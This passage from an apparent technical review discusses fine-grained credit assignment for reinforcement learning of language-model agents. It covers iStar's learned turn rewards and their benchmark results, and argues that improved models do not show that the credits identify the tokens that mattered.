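Finer credit should help most with agents, because one episode can contain many decisions. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called iStar, which trains a second model with a version of DPO on pairs of more and less successful episodes. The reward for a whole turn, including the agent's reasoning and its action, is the log ratio between this model and the agent's previous version. iStar then adds an advantage based on the turn rewards to the advantage for the whole episode.

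The tests included WebShop, a simulated shopping site where the agent must find and buy a requested item, and VisualSokoban, a puzzle where it pushes boxes onto targets. Both have checkable results. The agents were versions of Qwen2.5 with seven billion parameters. The baseline, RLOO, compares each episode's reward with the average reward of the other episodes and gives every token in the episode the same credit. The table shows success rates from one training run per method.

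| Source of credit | WebShop | VisualSokoban |
|---|---|---|
| Result of the episode only (RLOO) | 76.6% | 85.9% |
| Result and the game's own step rewards | Not available | 87.5% |
| Result plus learned rewards, merged before computing advantages | 81.3% | 88.3% |
| Result and learned rewards for tokens | 82.0% | 89.1% |
| Result and learned rewards for turns (iStar) | 89.1% | 93.0% |

Token rewards did worse than turn rewards on both tasks, but better than rewarding only the result. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference between token and turn rewards to noise. That fits the earlier finding that implicit rewards stabilize sooner when summed over a turn.

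The size of the difference is less certain. Over three runs on WebShop, iStar averaged 86.5%, with a spread of 2.8 points, so its single run in the table was a fairly good one. PRIME, an existing method with learned token rewards, averaged 81.5%, which makes the gap 5.0 points instead of 7.1. PRIME also trains its reward model differently. Liu and colleagues selected each method's best score on the validation tasks, which tends to make all the results higher than they would be on new tasks.

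iStar needs no extra rollouts, and it matched RLOO's WebShop score in about half as many steps. But it has to train a second model alongside the agent, so half the steps doesn't mean half the computing time.

A third task is closer to a preference. In SOTOPIA, two agents with private goals talk through a social situation, and GPT-4o scores how well each achieves its goal from 0 to 10. In the hard scenarios, a Llama 3.1 agent trained with GRPO scored 7.92 when it talked to a copy of itself and 6.68 when it talked to GPT-4o. iStar raised these scores to 8.06 and 7.16. The gains are 0.14 and 0.48 points, or about 2% and 7% of the baseline scores, though Liu and colleagues report them as 14% and 48%. The first gain is hardly larger than the spread between runs, about 0.1. They didn't compare token and turn rewards on this task, so their evidence that turn rewards work better comes only from tasks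 with checkable outcomes.

### Why a better model doesn't prove the credits right

Very different credits can have the same best policy, and even uniform credit improves models, so these gains don't establish that the credits are accurate about which tokens mattered.

In several of these experiments, training on the more plausible credits produced the weaker model. When Wu and colleagues restored the signs that P2T's formula ignores, accuracy fell from 53.8% to 52.6%. Agents solved more VisualSokoban puzzles when trained on the learned rewards than on the game's own step rewards, which are correct by definition. In *S2T-RLHF*, splitting the reward among sentences in proportion to their length still beat ordinary PPO by about 10 points, even though a sentence twice as long doesn't necessarily contribute twice as much.

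Seemingly minor details can matter as much as the credits themselves. P2T's accuracy was 53.8% when Wu and colleagues measured each token's influence by replacing it with a padding token. It fell to 50.3% when they used an end-of-turn token instead, slightly below the 50.6% they got without dividing the step scores.

New credits can also improve training for reasons unrelated to which tokens or steps receive them. They may make the updates larger or smaller, or keep the model learning from problems on which all its attempts get the same result. Late in training, the token-only version in *S2T-RLHF* had moved about 70% further from the reference policy than ordinary PPO had. Changing the learning rate or weakening the drift penalty could have produced some of that movement without new credits.

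A better control would keep each response's credits but shuffle them among its tokens, then train again with everything else unchanged. If the model improved just as much, the gain couldn't have come from crediting the right tokens. Hu and colleagues took a step in this direction by having ProbePO measure values at random positions instead of the selected ones. Average accuracy fell from 41.4% to 40.1%, which suggests that the choice of positions matters. But the credits still came from real changes in value, so the experiment doesn't test whether the right tokens received them.
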